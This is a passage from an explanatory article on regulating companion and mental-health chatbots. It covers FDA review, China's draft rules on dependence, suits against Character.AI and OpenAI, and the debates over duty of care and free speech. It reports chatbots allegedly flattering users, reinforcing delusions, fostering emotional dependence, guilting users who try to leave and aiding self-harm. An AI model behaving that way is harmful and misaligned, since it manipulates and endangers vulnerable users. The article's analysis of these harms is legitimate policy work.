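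The FDA has authorised Rejoyn, an app with structured exercises for adults who are already taking medication for depression. But it had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its outside advisers met in November 2025 to discuss the technology. The advisers considered how companies should test such devices and monitor them after release. Monitoring matters because a model update could change how a chatbot responds to a patient in crisis.

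### China's emphasis on dependence

China's rules on humanlike AI services began with a draft published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025. The draft addressed dependence much more directly than the American laws. It prohibited providers from having a design goal of replacing social contact or encouraging addiction. It also required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to let users leave easily, which would rule out a companion chatbot that ignores a goodbye.

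The Chinese draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, whereas European law restricts emotion recognition. Providers had to step in when they detected extreme emotions or addiction. If a user clearly talked about suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and try to reach a guardian or emergency contact.

This could help people who would never ask for help, but it requires companies to monitor everyone. If few users are dependent, most alarms could be false, as with screening for depression.

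### In court

The best-known case against Character.AI ended without a verdict. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and that the company had designed a dangerous product. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge found those claims legally plausible if her allegations were true, but did not decide whether they were.

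In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlements don't establish that the chatbot caused the deaths and other harms in those cases. Companies may settle because they expect to lose, or to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

OpenAI now faces dozens of private lawsuits. In one, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and has told the court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly right, since a chatbot can give a crisis number in one message and harmful information in another.

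In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others, while OpenAI misled people about its safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want damages, penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can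 show that the models share human values.

OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and says that no system can be perfect. The states' claims are still allegations. Some resemble documented behaviour, since OpenAI admitted that its April 2025 update flattered users and fuelled their anger. But a model's sycophancy doesn't prove that the company deceived consumers or that the flattery caused a particular injury.

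The states are relying on consumer protection law, a strategy that Newsroom America says won $942 million from Meta. This strategy may work better here than the families' claims. A family usually has to prove that the product caused one person's death, which is difficult when that person was already unwell, whereas a state can often win penalties by showing that a company misled the public, without proving what caused each injury.

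### Should companies owe users a duty of care?

A duty of care would require chatbot companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, even when no specific rule covers it. American courts sometimes explain what is reasonable with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it skips a precaution when:

$$B < P \times L$$

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a crisis detection system costs $2 million a year and has a 50% chance of preventing a death that a court would value at $10 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so the company should pay for the system. A neutral reply to a goodbye costs the company almost nothing beyond the lost minutes of use, so even a small risk of harm would justify it.

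The main difficulty is estimating P, because nobody knows how often chatbots cause severe harm, and the companies hold most of the data that could show this. A duty of care would give them a reason to find out, which is one of the strongest arguments for imposing one. Companies such as OpenAI, which estimates how many users show signs of suicidal planning each week, would struggle to argue that crises are unforeseeable.

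In the United States, companies can object that such a duty would violate free speech. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's words and the public's right to receive them. The judge in Garcia's case declined to treat the output as protected speech at that early stage, but her decision doesn't bind other courts. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, which suggests that protecting minors isn't always enough to justify restricting what they see or hear.

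Legislators often respond that they are regulating a product's design, not its speech. This argument works better for a break reminder or an age check than for a chatbot that says it will be heartbroken if the user leaves, because the chatbot's manipulative feature is itself speech. A law against all emotionally manipulative replies could also cover dialogue that a chatbot writes for a novelist's jealous character. A rule against making it harder to leave after the user has said goodbye would be much narrower and probably easier to defend.

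The objection that regulation hinders innovation is partly about money and partly about access. A large company can afford lawyers and clinical reviewers more easily than a small developer of disability aids can. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a Californian bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms, warning that it might amount to a ban on minors using such tools. An unclear legal duty could have a similar effect on adults if companies stopped their chatbots from discussing depression at all, including with people who have nobody else to ask.

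These objections are stronger against making companies liable for every bad outcome than against requiring reasonable precautions. A company could test long conversations, investigate reports of harm and stop its AI companions from pressuring people to keep talking, while still offering warmth, memory and emotional support. If someone was harmed anyway, a court would examine what the company knew and what it had done about it.
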